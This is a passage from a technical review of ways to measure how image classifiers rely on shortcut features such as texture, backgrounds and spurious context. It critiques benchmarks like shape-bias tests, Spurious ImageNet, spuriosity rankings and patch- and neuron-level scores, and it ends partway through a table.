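The original paper contains some evidence against these objections. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so the networks could recognise each texture before the transfer. In one control experiment, they told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture's class, and the answers still showed a substantial shape bias. But the icons remained on the screen, so this control does not rule out their influence.

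In another control, Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another and left the background white. People still favoured shape, and the networks favoured texture less strongly than before. Texture in the background may therefore have added to the original effect, although Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret.

### Removing one feature at a time

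Burgert and colleagues weaken one feature in ordinary photographs, instead of putting two features in conflict, and measure how much accuracy remains. They disrupt overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduce texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

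They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 50 photographs from each of the 16 classes. People chose their answers from a list of class names instead of icons. Each figure below is accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
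| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape hurt the basic ResNet50's performance far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also conclude that modern training can make CNNs less dependent on local shape.

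The title of their paper overstates the conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues also denied that the bias was inherent, since they attributed it to the training data. Reducing texture lowered the basic ResNet50's accuracy by about 20 per cent but people's by only 2 per cent, so the network still depended on texture much more than people did.

The alterations also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained in the altered pictures. An almost identical smoothing filter left 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. Some of the difference between the two drops may therefore come from removing more shape than texture. Burgert and colleagues add that the alterations can introduce artefacts, such as the edges of shuffled blocks.

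Even with perfect alterations, suppression would measure whether a classifier needs a feature that normally helps it, while the cue-conflict test would measure which feature prevails when two disagree. Suppose a network can recognise an elephant from either its skin or its outline. Removing only one of these features would not make it less accurate, although it uses both. The same network may well answer "elephant" for a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, so it can prefer texture in a conflict without needing it in ordinary photographs.

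Models rank differently depending on which feature is suppressed. EfficientNet kept more of its accuracy than the modern ResNet50 when texture was suppressed, but much less when local shape was suppressed. CLIP was closest to people on three of the four alterations and second closest on the fourth.

### Testing shape and texture on separate images

Kim and colleagues still compare shape with texture but put the two cues in separate pictures. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each class has 300 pictures. The shape pictures show white contours on a black background, and the texture pictures show rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures, so both cues are much clearer than in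 the original test.

The metric gives each picture a score of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all its classes. A correct class in first place scores 1, in second place 0.5, and in hundredth place 0.01. Shape sensitivity is the average score over the shape pictures, and texture sensitivity is the average over the texture pictures. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Reporting the sensitivities as well shows whether a network recognises both cues well or neither well.

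Conclusions about models change with the new images. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 77 per cent on the original images and 49 per cent on the new ones. Swin, a network that combines information from neighbouring regions step by step, showed less shape preference than the standard vision transformer on the original images but higher shape sensitivity on the new ones. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations designed to fool the network, appeared to increase shape preference strongly on the original images but had no significant effect on the new ones.

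Kim and colleagues treat that last result as evidence for their benchmark because they did not expect adversarial training to affect either cue. But *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this training made CNNs more shape-biased. When Kim and colleagues included classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the results became mixed and statistically insignificant, even for networks whose training strongly encouraged the use of shape. The benchmark also cannot measure how often the texture of one class would mislead a network about an object with the shape of another, because none of its images contain conflicting cues.

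Heinert and colleagues also separate the cues, but they make both versions from the same photograph. For the shape version, they spread colour along edges but not across them, which blurs surfaces and keeps outlines. For the texture version, they divide the picture into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a randomly chosen piece of the same picture. If Q_S and Q_T are a network's accuracies on the two versions, and s and t are the averages of these accuracies over all the networks tested, then

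cue-decomposition shape bias = (Q_S/s) / (Q_S/s + Q_T/t).

Dividing by the averages corrects for one version being harder than the other, but it also makes 50 per cent represent the average balance between shape and texture across the 43 networks in the study. ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, classified 83.8 per cent of the shape versions and 96.9 per cent of the texture versions correctly. Its score was still 56.3 per cent, which means only that it leans further towards shape than that average, although Heinert and colleagues would read the score as a bias towards shape. Adding other networks to the study could move the score below 50 per cent without any change to ConvNeXt.

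The ranking of models mostly stays the same, with a rank correlation of 0.905 with the original shape bias, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is the best evidence that the original test ranks networks sensibly despite its flawed images. It is not fully independent evidence, because Heinert and colleagues compared several ways of making the texture version, and the one they adopted agreed best with the original test. Shuffling square patches instead gave a correlation of only 0.268.

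They also tested which metric best predicts a network's robustness to noise, blur and other damage to an image. The original shape bias had a rank correlation of 0.793 with robustness, and their own shape bias had 0.707. A third metric, (Q_S + Q_T)/(2Q_O), where Q_O is the accuracy on the original photographs, reached 0.951. It uses the same altered pictures as their shape bias, so the improvement must come from the formula, which keeps the absolute accuracies that a ratio of shape to texture discards.

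### Features that predict the class equally well

A network trained on ImageNet might rely more on texture than on shape because texture predicts the class better in ImageNet, or because texture is easier for networks to learn. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, rule out the first explanation by making several features equally predictive in training. With three classes, for example, every training image of class 1 might be small, red and square, and every image of class 2 larger, green and round. Any one of these features is then enough to classify the training set perfectly.

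The test images contain every combination of the features. For K features with L values each, the accuracy for feature k is

acc_k = (1/L^K) × Σ P(prediction = the class that feature k indicates),

where the sum runs over all L^K combinations. Every test image stays in the denominator, unlike in the shape-bias formula. A network that follows only colour has an accuracy of 100 per cent for colour and 1/L for every other feature, because the features still agree by chance in some combinations. With three classes, a score of 33 per cent for shape is therefore compatible with no use of shape at all.

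Scimeca and colleagues tested three kinds of network on simple drawings that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. All three preferred colour, with accuracies for colour near 100 per cent. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to follow ethnicity first, then gender, then age. The order was largely the same across ten training runs with different starting weights. When the researchers left out the preferred feature, the networks favoured size in the drawings and gender in the faces. The researchers attribute the preferences to simplicity, arguing that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones.

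None of the three labelled features fully explained the networks' perfect or near-perfect accuracy on faces in which all the features agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had found another, unlabelled feature.

### When texture is a spurious feature

Scimeca and colleagues do not have to decide in advance which feature is the right one, but anyone who treats texture decisions as shortcut errors does. The choice isn't obvious, because an elephant's wrinkled skin is part of the animal, unlike the water around a waterbird. In the cue-conflict experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people that there was no right or wrong answer.

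For some classes, texture is a core feature. Kim and colleagues include cheetahs and brain coral among the classes that people recognise mainly by texture. Burgert and colleagues found that when they reduced texture, accuracy fell substantially on all five of their aerial and satellite image collections, where classes such as fields and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns. In most of their medical collections, colour mattered more. Training a network to ignore texture or colour in these tasks could remove information it needs.

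For other classes, it is unclear what a texture decision means. The surface of a car or a boat is often plain metal, which does little to identify the class. The "texture" of a bottle is a picture of many bottles, so a network that classifies the image as "bottle" may be recognising their shape. It is therefore better to report texture decisions separately for each texture class, and to count them as shortcut errors only where texture does not help to define the class.

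A high shape bias doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a larger, abstract shape. A ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in the style of other pictures has a high shape bias, but it recognised the larger shape in only 14.3 per cent of the scenes. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised it in 8.7 per cent, and their own gradually trained network in 36.2 per cent. The network trained on repainted images still grouped the pictures mainly by scene in its internal representation. The cue-conflict test could not have revealed this, because its objects come from photographs with white backgrounds.

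## Measuring reliance on natural spurious features in ImageNet

The tests described so far start from a feature that someone has already identified, such as a watermark or a texture. In ImageNet, such features have rarely been identified in advance. The dataset has 1,000 classes, with roughly 1,300 training images and 50 validation images each. Every image has a class label but no label for its background or the other objects in it, so there are no groups to compare. Wang and colleagues add that people cannot look through a million images at once, and that a network may not use the same patterns a person would.

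Two projects get around this by using a trained network to find candidate features for each class and asking people to judge which are spurious. Spurious ImageNet (Neuhaus et al.) collects photographs that show a class's spurious feature without its object, and measures how often a classifier falsely predicts the class. Spuriosity Rankings (Moayeri et al.) sorts each class's images by how strongly they show its spurious features, and measures how many the classifier misclassifies when those features are weak.

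### From network components to photographs

Let ψ(x) be the list of the terms w_k1·z₁, …, w_kd·z_d that a network's last layer adds up to score image x for class k, and ψ̄ its average over the training images of that class. Neuhaus and colleagues apply principal component analysis to these lists. This finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …, ordered by how much the training images of the class vary along them. Component l then contributes

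α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, v_l⟩

to the score, where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The α's add up exactly to the difference between the image's score and the class average. If a photograph's hummingbird score is 4 above average and one component contributes 3, that component accounts for three quarters of the difference. One of the hummingbird components responds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15 per cent of the class's training images.

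To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image and adjust its pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximize α_l. They use an adversarially trained ResNet50 because the same procedure produces meaningless noise on an ordinary network. They generate images for the 128 components of each class that vary most, and keep the ten components whose images receive the highest probability for the class. If the resulting image shows a feeder with no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the prediction.

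A person then looks at this synthetic image, the five training images with the highest α_l, and heat maps of the regions that activate the component. The component counts as spurious if the synthetic image mainly shows something other than the class object, all five training images contain it, and the heat maps mostly highlight regions outside the class object. One researcher went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components as spurious. A second labeller disagreed with 15, which left 322 components in 233 classes.

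For the test set, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of these features, each from a different class. They searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for images with a high α_l, and kept 75 per feature in which two people agreed that the feature was present and the class object absent. The 7,500 photographs show, for example, feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and flags without flagpoles. They are unedited, so they avoid the artefacts of pasted watermarks or masked regions.

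### Class extension and shared features

The photographs can reveal both harms that Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish. In a spurious class extension, a classifier labels bird feeders without a bird as "hummingbird". With a spurious shared feature, a classifier mistakes images of one class for another because the feature occurs with both. For example, ImageNet classifiers label many fountains with a water jet as "fireboat", because jets appear more often with fireboats in the training set.

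Ordinary test accuracy can reveal only the second harm, because the validation set includes those fountains, which count as errors, but no pictures of a feeder on its own. One feature can cause both harms. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a feeder that four networks classify as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Spurious ImageNet guarantees only that class k is absent from a photograph, so its score does not separate the two harms.

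### The AUC score

For each of the 100 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues compare the 50 validation images of the class with the 75 feature-only photographs. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of the 3,750 possible pairs of a class image and a feature-only image in which the class image receives the higher probability for class k, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means every class image scores above every feature-only image, and 0.5 means the probability does not separate the two sets. The benchmark's overall score is the mean AUC over the 100 classes.

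The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not on which class the network predicts. The invented cases below show how far the AUC can diverge from the network's predictions. In case C, some other class has a probability of 0.5 on every image.

| Case | Probability of class k on class images | On feature-only images | AUC | Feature-only images assigned to class k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
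| A | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 | 0% |
| C | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0 | 0% |

Classifier A has a perfect score although it mislabels every feature-only image. Neuhaus and colleagues warn about this and give a real example, a version of the large convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. It has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, but still classifies most of the photographs of handwriting as quills (71 per cent in the paper's text, 76 per cent in a figure caption).

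The AUC can also fall for reasons other than false predictions. If a network gives a low probability to hummingbirds that have no feeder beside them, those images rank below some of the feature-only images, so a missing cue also lowers the AUC. For some classes, the validation images barely show the object. A hockey puck is often too small to see, so both sets of images mostly show players and the edge of the rink. The same ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.69 for "puck" and assigns all 75 feature-only photographs to that class.

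The directed error rate on the same photographs is easier to interpret. MaungMaung and colleagues measured it for six of the classes on four networks. Across the networks, it ranged from 95 to 100 per cent for flagpole and from 39 to 51 per cent for koala, whose spurious feature is foliage. The range was wider for hummingbird, from 33 per cent for a vision transformer to 93 per cent for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

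### Photographs that already fooled a classifier

These rates overstate how often such photographs mislead a network, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had already predicted class k for it.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that each of the four classifiers mislabels a random 10 per cent of 1,000 feeder photographs, independently of the others. At least two of them would be wrong on about 52 photographs. Each of the four would mislabel about 52 per cent of those, while an equally accurate fifth classifier that makes independent mistakes would still mislabel only about 10 per cent. Real networks share many of their mistakes, so the selection distorts comparisons between them less, but the selected photographs are then misleading for all of them. The benchmark can show that a shortcut exists, but not how often it causes errors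 in everyday photographs.

In a small check without the filter, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten feature-only photographs each for hummingbird, gondola and flagpole, without using any predictions or components to select them. Their adversarially trained ResNet50 assigned 6, 8 and 7 of these to the corresponding class, or 70 per cent overall. On the filtered photographs for the same classes, MaungMaung and colleagues measured 93 to 100 per cent for what appears to be the same network. The filter therefore raises the rate, but the network also takes these shortcuts on unfiltered photographs. With only 30 photographs, the 95 per cent interval for the unfiltered rate is about 54 to 86 per cent, and the three classes were not a random sample.

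Neuhaus and colleagues also used the same 30 photographs to test whether spurious components caused the false predictions. They subtracted the contribution of each class's spurious components from the network's score for that class whenever the contribution was positive. The number of photographs classified as "flagpole" fell from 21 to 7, and the average probability for that class fell from 0.70 to 0.05. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set fell by only 0.6 points. The components that people had marked as spurious therefore caused most of these false predictions.

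### Results by model

The table shows some of the dozens of networks that Neuhaus and colleagues scored, all from 2023 or earlier. Accuracy is for the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4 | 0.630 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 82.8 | 0.748 |
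| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1 | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8 | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0 | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | – | 0.943 |
| BEiTv2-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.4 | 0.921 |
| BEiTv2-L | ImageNet-21k | – | 0.951 |

More accurate networks tend to score higher, with exceptions such as ResNet101. The first network in the table, an adversarially trained ResNet50, supplied the components and was one of the four networks used as a filter, which should lower its score. But a second adversarially trained ResNet50 scored only 0.651 even though it had no part in the selection. Both networks are also much less accurate than the others, so their low scores may be partly due to low probabilities on the class images.

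Training on ImageNet-21k helps most. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this to its finer classes, which include separate ones for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Part of the improvement may come simply from having a correct answer available, since the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes don't include "flag". But most of the gain remains after further training on ImageNet, which removes the extra classes, so the network does seem to have learned to tell the objects apart. Even then, the AUC can be as low as 0.5 for classes such as bakery, flagpole and pole.

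Neuhaus and colleagues write that the further training lowers the score for several families of network, including Swin. In their table, however, the score rises from 0.808 to 0.877 for the smaller Swin and from 0.820 to 0.898 for the larger one.

### Ranking images by their spurious features

Wang and colleagues use only images already in ImageNet, whereas Spurious ImageNet needs new photographs. Both methods start from an adversarially trained ResNet50, but Wang and colleagues examine individual neurons, the numbers in its representation, instead of combinations of them. For each class, they take the five neurons that contribute most to the class score on average. Five online workers look at the training images that activate each neuron most, along with heat maps and versions of the images that exaggerate whatever the neuron responds to. The workers then decide whether the neuron responds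 mainly to the main object, a separate object or the background.

This gives 5,000 class-neuron pairs. Workers judged 630 of them, in 357 classes, to be spurious by majority vote. Some votes were close. For one Alpine ibex neuron, three workers thought it focused on the mountain or background and two thought it focused on the animal, so it counts as spurious.

Let S(c) be the set of neurons that count as spurious for class c, r_i(x) the activation of neuron i on image x, and μ_ic and σ_ic the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the images of class c. The spuriosity of the image is

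spuriosity(x, c) = (1/|S(c)|) × Σ over i in S(c) of (r_i(x) − μ_ic)/σ_ic.

Suppose that "otter" had two spurious neurons, one for water and one for rocks. A photograph with a water activation of 6, where the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, scores 2 for water. If its rock activation is 1, where the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, it scores −0.5 for rocks. Its spuriosity is the average of the two scores, 0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a neuron with large activations from dominating the average, but an image with one strong cue can still get a moderate score if its other cue is weak.

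The spurious gap of a class is the classifier's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Because all of these images belong to the class, the gap measures how much accuracy falls when the spurious cue is missing, not how often the cue leads to false predictions of the class. The high- and low-spuriosity images are not matched pairs, so they may differ in more than the cue. For example, otters on land may differ from otters in water in more than the background.

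Some of the 643 classes without an annotated feature also have shortcuts. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the neuron annotation lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including hummingbird, koala and freight car. One reason is that the top five neurons of a class often respond to nearly the same images. For "groom", the workers judged three such neurons spurious and a fourth core, although all four respond to very similar pictures.

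### Results for 89 models

Wang and colleagues computed the gaps for 89 networks. Every network was less accurate on the low-ranked images, by about 10 to 30 percentage points on average over the 357 classes. They also fitted a line to predict accuracy on the low-ranked images from accuracy on the high-ranked ones. CLIP networks without further training on ImageNet did much better than the line predicts, and adversarially trained networks did worst. The paper's introduction reverses these two groups, but the detailed results clearly support the order given here.

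The gap's variance between classes was 3.1 times its variance between networks. For an average pair of networks, the gaps of the 357 classes had a correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network's training data influences its biases far more than its training method does.

Both figures probably overstate the case. With ten images on each side and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is about 18 points for the gap of a single class and about 1 point for the average over 357 classes, so sampling error alone makes classes look more variable than networks. All 89 networks also classified the same 20 images per class. If the ten low-ranked photographs of a class include several blurred ones, every network will have a large gap for that class, and the correlation will rise without any shared shortcut. The CLIP networks without further training provide better support,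 because they learned from different data and their gaps had the lowest correlation with those of the other networks.

A small gap is not always good either. Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class. This reduced the gap to below 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. But accuracy on high-ranked images was far lower than after retraining on randomly chosen images, so part of the gap closed because the networks got worse on these easy images.

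### Negative gaps

In 15.7 per cent of the classes, the networks did better when the spurious feature was weak. The clearest example is "car wheel", with an average gap of −54.2 points. One of its spurious features is the body of the car, which is a core feature of classes such as "sports car". A photograph of the whole car therefore raises the scores of those classes more than the score of "car wheel", and the network predicts one of them. Wang and colleagues call this a spurious feature collision. It should be possible in many classes, because 63.8 per cent of the spurious features they found are core features of another class.

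A collision can be a genuine error, or it can reflect an incomplete label. If a photograph labelled "car wheel" shows an entire car, for example, the prediction "sports car" is arguably right. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues used a later relabelling of the validation set that lists every class visible in each image. Over the whole set, 14 per cent of images contain objects from more than one class. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, the share was 80 per cent among the top tenth of images by spuriosity and 8 per cent among the bottom tenth. A tenth of a class is only five validation images, so these shares represent about 20 and 2 images out of 25, but the difference is too large to be chance.

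Negative gaps are therefore more useful for finding doubtful labels than as evidence that a network has failed. They also distort averages, since gaps of 30 and −30 points in two classes average to zero even though the feature strongly affects both. It is better to report positive and negative gaps separately and to check the labels behind the most negative ones.

### Newer models

Recent work more often applies these benchmarks' ideas, classes and photographs to newer models than repeats their exact scores. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests multimodal language models, which answer written questions about images. It uses a language model to list objects that often accompany a class, and an object detector to rank images by how clearly each object appears. It then asks each tested model whether the class object is in the image, and compares the answers for the 50 highest-ranked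 and 50 lowest-ranked images. The results below are averages over the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, measured on ordinary ImageNet images.

| Model | Object present: "yes" with cue (%) | "Yes" without cue (%) | Object absent: "yes" with cue (%) | "Yes" without cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
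| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

The first pair of columns measures the harm from a missing cue, and the second pair measures the harm from a misleading one. Both harms appear in every model, including Qwen3.5 from 2026. Hosseini and colleagues write that false "yes" answers are at least 18 times as common when the cue is present, but the ratio for Qwen3.5 is about 10.

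For each class and model, the table uses the cue with the largest gap, so chance inflates the figures somewhat. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found that chance alone does not explain them, but they caution against using the results to compare models.

They also tested three of the models on photographs from Spurious ImageNet. The models wrongly reported the object in 9.5 to 12.5 per cent of cases with the cue present and 1.2 to 2.2 per cent without the cue. These rates are much lower than the classifiers' directed error rates, but a model can answer "no" to a question about a hummingbird, while an ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 classes even when none fits.

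Shortcuts from the benchmark can also persist in newer classifiers. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained a last layer on top of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, to separate ImageNet's freight cars from its passenger cars. They generated copies of the pictures with one feature changed and checked whether the prediction flipped. Graffiti, the feature that Neuhaus and colleagues had found for freight cars, still influenced the classifier. So did a view straight down a railway track, which was not on the earlier list. Pretraining on other data did not prevent either shortcut, which fits the view that they come from ImageNet's pictures.

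A spurious feature can also make a classifier miss an object that is plainly in the picture. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) tested a CLIP network with a last layer trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 generated pictures for each description. The network recognised every peafowl in pictures made from "a photo of a peafowl", so the control rate was zero. When the description was "firemen and a peafowl", it recognised 5.3 per cent and classified 93.4 per cent as "fire truck", which gives an excess directed error rate of 93.4 points. The peafowl is probably smaller when it shares the picture with firemen, which may explain some of the lost accuracy, but size alone would not explain why nearly all the errors were "fire truck".

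## Measuring reliance from image regions and neurons

Spurious ImageNet and the spuriosity rankings use a network's neurons to select photographs, then measure how the network classifies them. Other metrics locate the part of an image or network that a prediction depends on, and some can point to a feature that nobody has labelled.

### Adding noise to one region

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, damage one region of a picture and record how far accuracy falls. They studied 232 ImageNet classes. Online workers labelled neurons as core or spurious for each class, in the procedure that Wang and colleagues later applied to all 1,000. For each neuron, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class that activate it most, with a map m of where in the image it responds. They then added noise to each image x:

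x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength. They chose noise over black rectangles because the networks had not trained on images with blacked-out regions, so accuracy might fall for that reason alone.

For the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4 per cent of the 65 images. Adding noise to a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

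Singla and Feizi define core accuracy as accuracy with noise added to the spurious regions, and spurious accuracy as accuracy with noise added to the core regions. A good classifier should therefore have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. Across all classes, however, both kinds of noise lowered the accuracy of four standard networks by similar amounts at every noise strength. They conclude that the networks do not differentiate between core and spurious regions.

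This comparison is rough because the two accuracies come from different sets of images and the maps may cover only part of a feature. The networks were also trained on these images with the correct labels.

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) covers 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues and provides outlines of their objects. A tester can use these outlines to damage or remove the object itself instead of relying on a neuron's approximate map.

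### Relative foreground sensitivity

The fall in accuracy also depends on how well a network copes with noise in general. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, correct for this with relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Then

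RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. Suppose a network scores 90 per cent with a noisy background and 70 per cent with a noisy object. Its average is 80 per cent, so the largest possible gap is 40 points (between 100 and 60 per cent), and its RFS is 20/40 = 0.5. A network that scores 60 and 40 per cent has the same 20-point gap, but its RFS is 0.2 because the gap could have been 100 points. A negative RFS means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

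The test uses about 26,000 ImageNet images, sorted into ten classes, in which people outlined the objects. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network for these classes. On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below standard ResNets, and networks such as CLIP also tended to have a low RFS. For ships and birds, noise on the background often hurt performance more than noise on the object.

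Adversarially trained networks also did worst in the spuriosity rankings of Wang and colleagues. That test uses unaltered photographs, which suggests that the networks' low RFS is not just an unusual reaction to noise. The result also raises a doubt about Salient ImageNet, which took its spurious features from an adversarially trained network, because other networks may rely on different features.

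A background can influence a prediction without doing harm. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing spurious features reduced accuracy and affected some groups more than others. Water may help a network recognise a half-hidden otter without leading it to label other animals in water as otters. RFS does not distinguish this network from one that also mislabels those animals.

### Removing one patch at a time

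A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. It can process a picture with some tokens missing, so a tester doesn't have to fill the gap with black or noise. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to measure the influence of each patch k:

Δ_k = p − p₋ₖ,

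where p is the probability of the true class for the whole picture and p₋ₖ is its probability without patch k. They then compare the patches inside and outside the bounding box, a rectangle that an annotator drew around the object. Their two token spuriosity indices (TSI) use the average and the maximum influence:

- A-TSI = (average Δ outside the box) / (average Δ inside the box)
- M-TSI = (maximum Δ outside the box) / (maximum Δ inside the box)

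If the most influential patch outside the box has a Δ of 0.06 and the most influential patch inside has a Δ of 0.04, M-TSI is 1.5. Kang and colleagues interpret values above 1 as a sign of spurious correlation.

The test covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes but left out 11,221 validation images in which the box covers more than 160 of the 196 patches. The three networks have the same architecture but were trained differently. One learned from labels, while DINO and MAE first learned from unlabelled images. The table gives mean scores for images that all three networks classified correctly and for images that at least one misclassified.

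| Training | M-TSI, all correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, all correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO has the lowest score in every column, although its M-TSI on the misclassified images is almost the same as MAE's. Kang and colleagues suggest that DINO may be the most robust of the three, but they did not test whether its accuracy drops less on unusual backgrounds. They also write that both scores are generally lower on correctly classified images. This is true of M-TSI in their results, but A-TSI is higher on those images for two of the three networks.

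M-TSI is biased when the object is small, because the maximum over many patches tends to be higher than the maximum over few. Suppose that an object covers 16 of the 196 patches and that every patch's influence is drawn at random from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The expected maximum is about 1.8 standard deviations among the object patches and 2.7 among the other 180, which gives a ratio of about 1.5 even though background patches have no more influence on average than object patches.

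For all three networks, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" have the highest average M-TSI values on correctly classified images, and the objects in these classes are usually tiny. The networks may well rely on context for these classes, as the Spurious ImageNet results for "puck" also suggest. But M-TSI probably exaggerates the difference between these classes and those with larger objects.

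The box can also exclude part of what defines the class. In one picture labelled "rapeseed", the box surrounds only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the scores as measures of reliance on whatever lies outside the annotated region.

Removing patches one at a time can hide reliance on a large background. If 50 patches show water, removing one may have almost no effect because 49 remain, even though the network depends on the water. On correctly classified images, removing the most influential patch lowered the label-trained network's probability for the true class by 0.06 on average, while removing the top 20 patches together lowered it by 0.20.

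The scores have been only partly checked against other evidence. Kang and colleagues ran a noise test on 4,375 images from 20 Salient ImageNet classes and compared its results with the scores. The two methods agreed on whether the spurious or the core region mattered more for 59.5 to 79.5 per cent of the images, depending on the network and the score. Some of this agreement could be chance, since two independent methods that each found the core region more important in 75 per cent of images would agree on 62.5 per cent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against known spurious correlations.

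The maps of influential patches are still useful for finding features to test. In several ImageNet pictures they highlighted a watermark that no annotator had marked. A tester could then add that watermark to other images, as Li and colleagues did with ImageNet-W.

### Scoring individual neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, score the neurons in a network's internal representation. They use Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the image regions associated with a neuron's response. For neuron i and image j, let B_ij be the set of hottest pixels and M_j the set of pixels that show the spurious feature. The neuron spurious score is their average overlap over N images:

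s_i = (1/N) × Σ over j of |B_ij ∩ M_j| / |B_ij|,

where | | counts pixels. If 30 of a neuron's 40 hottest pixels lie on a coloured patch in every image, its score is 0.75. The score needs a baseline because it depends on the feature's size. A neuron with randomly placed hot pixels would score about 0.02 for a patch that covers 2 per cent of the picture, but 0.7 for a background that covers 70 per cent.

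Le and colleagues tested the score on Waterbirds and the skin images with coloured patches, which are both two-class tasks. In a ResNet18 trained on the skin images, removing the neurons with scores above 0.7 from the last layer raised WGA only from 37 to 40 per cent. Two stronger interventions show that the score is only loosely connected to behaviour: retraining the last layer on balanced data, as Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, and PruSC, which removes connections throughout the network.

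| ResNet18 on skin images | Mean neuron score | WGA (%) |
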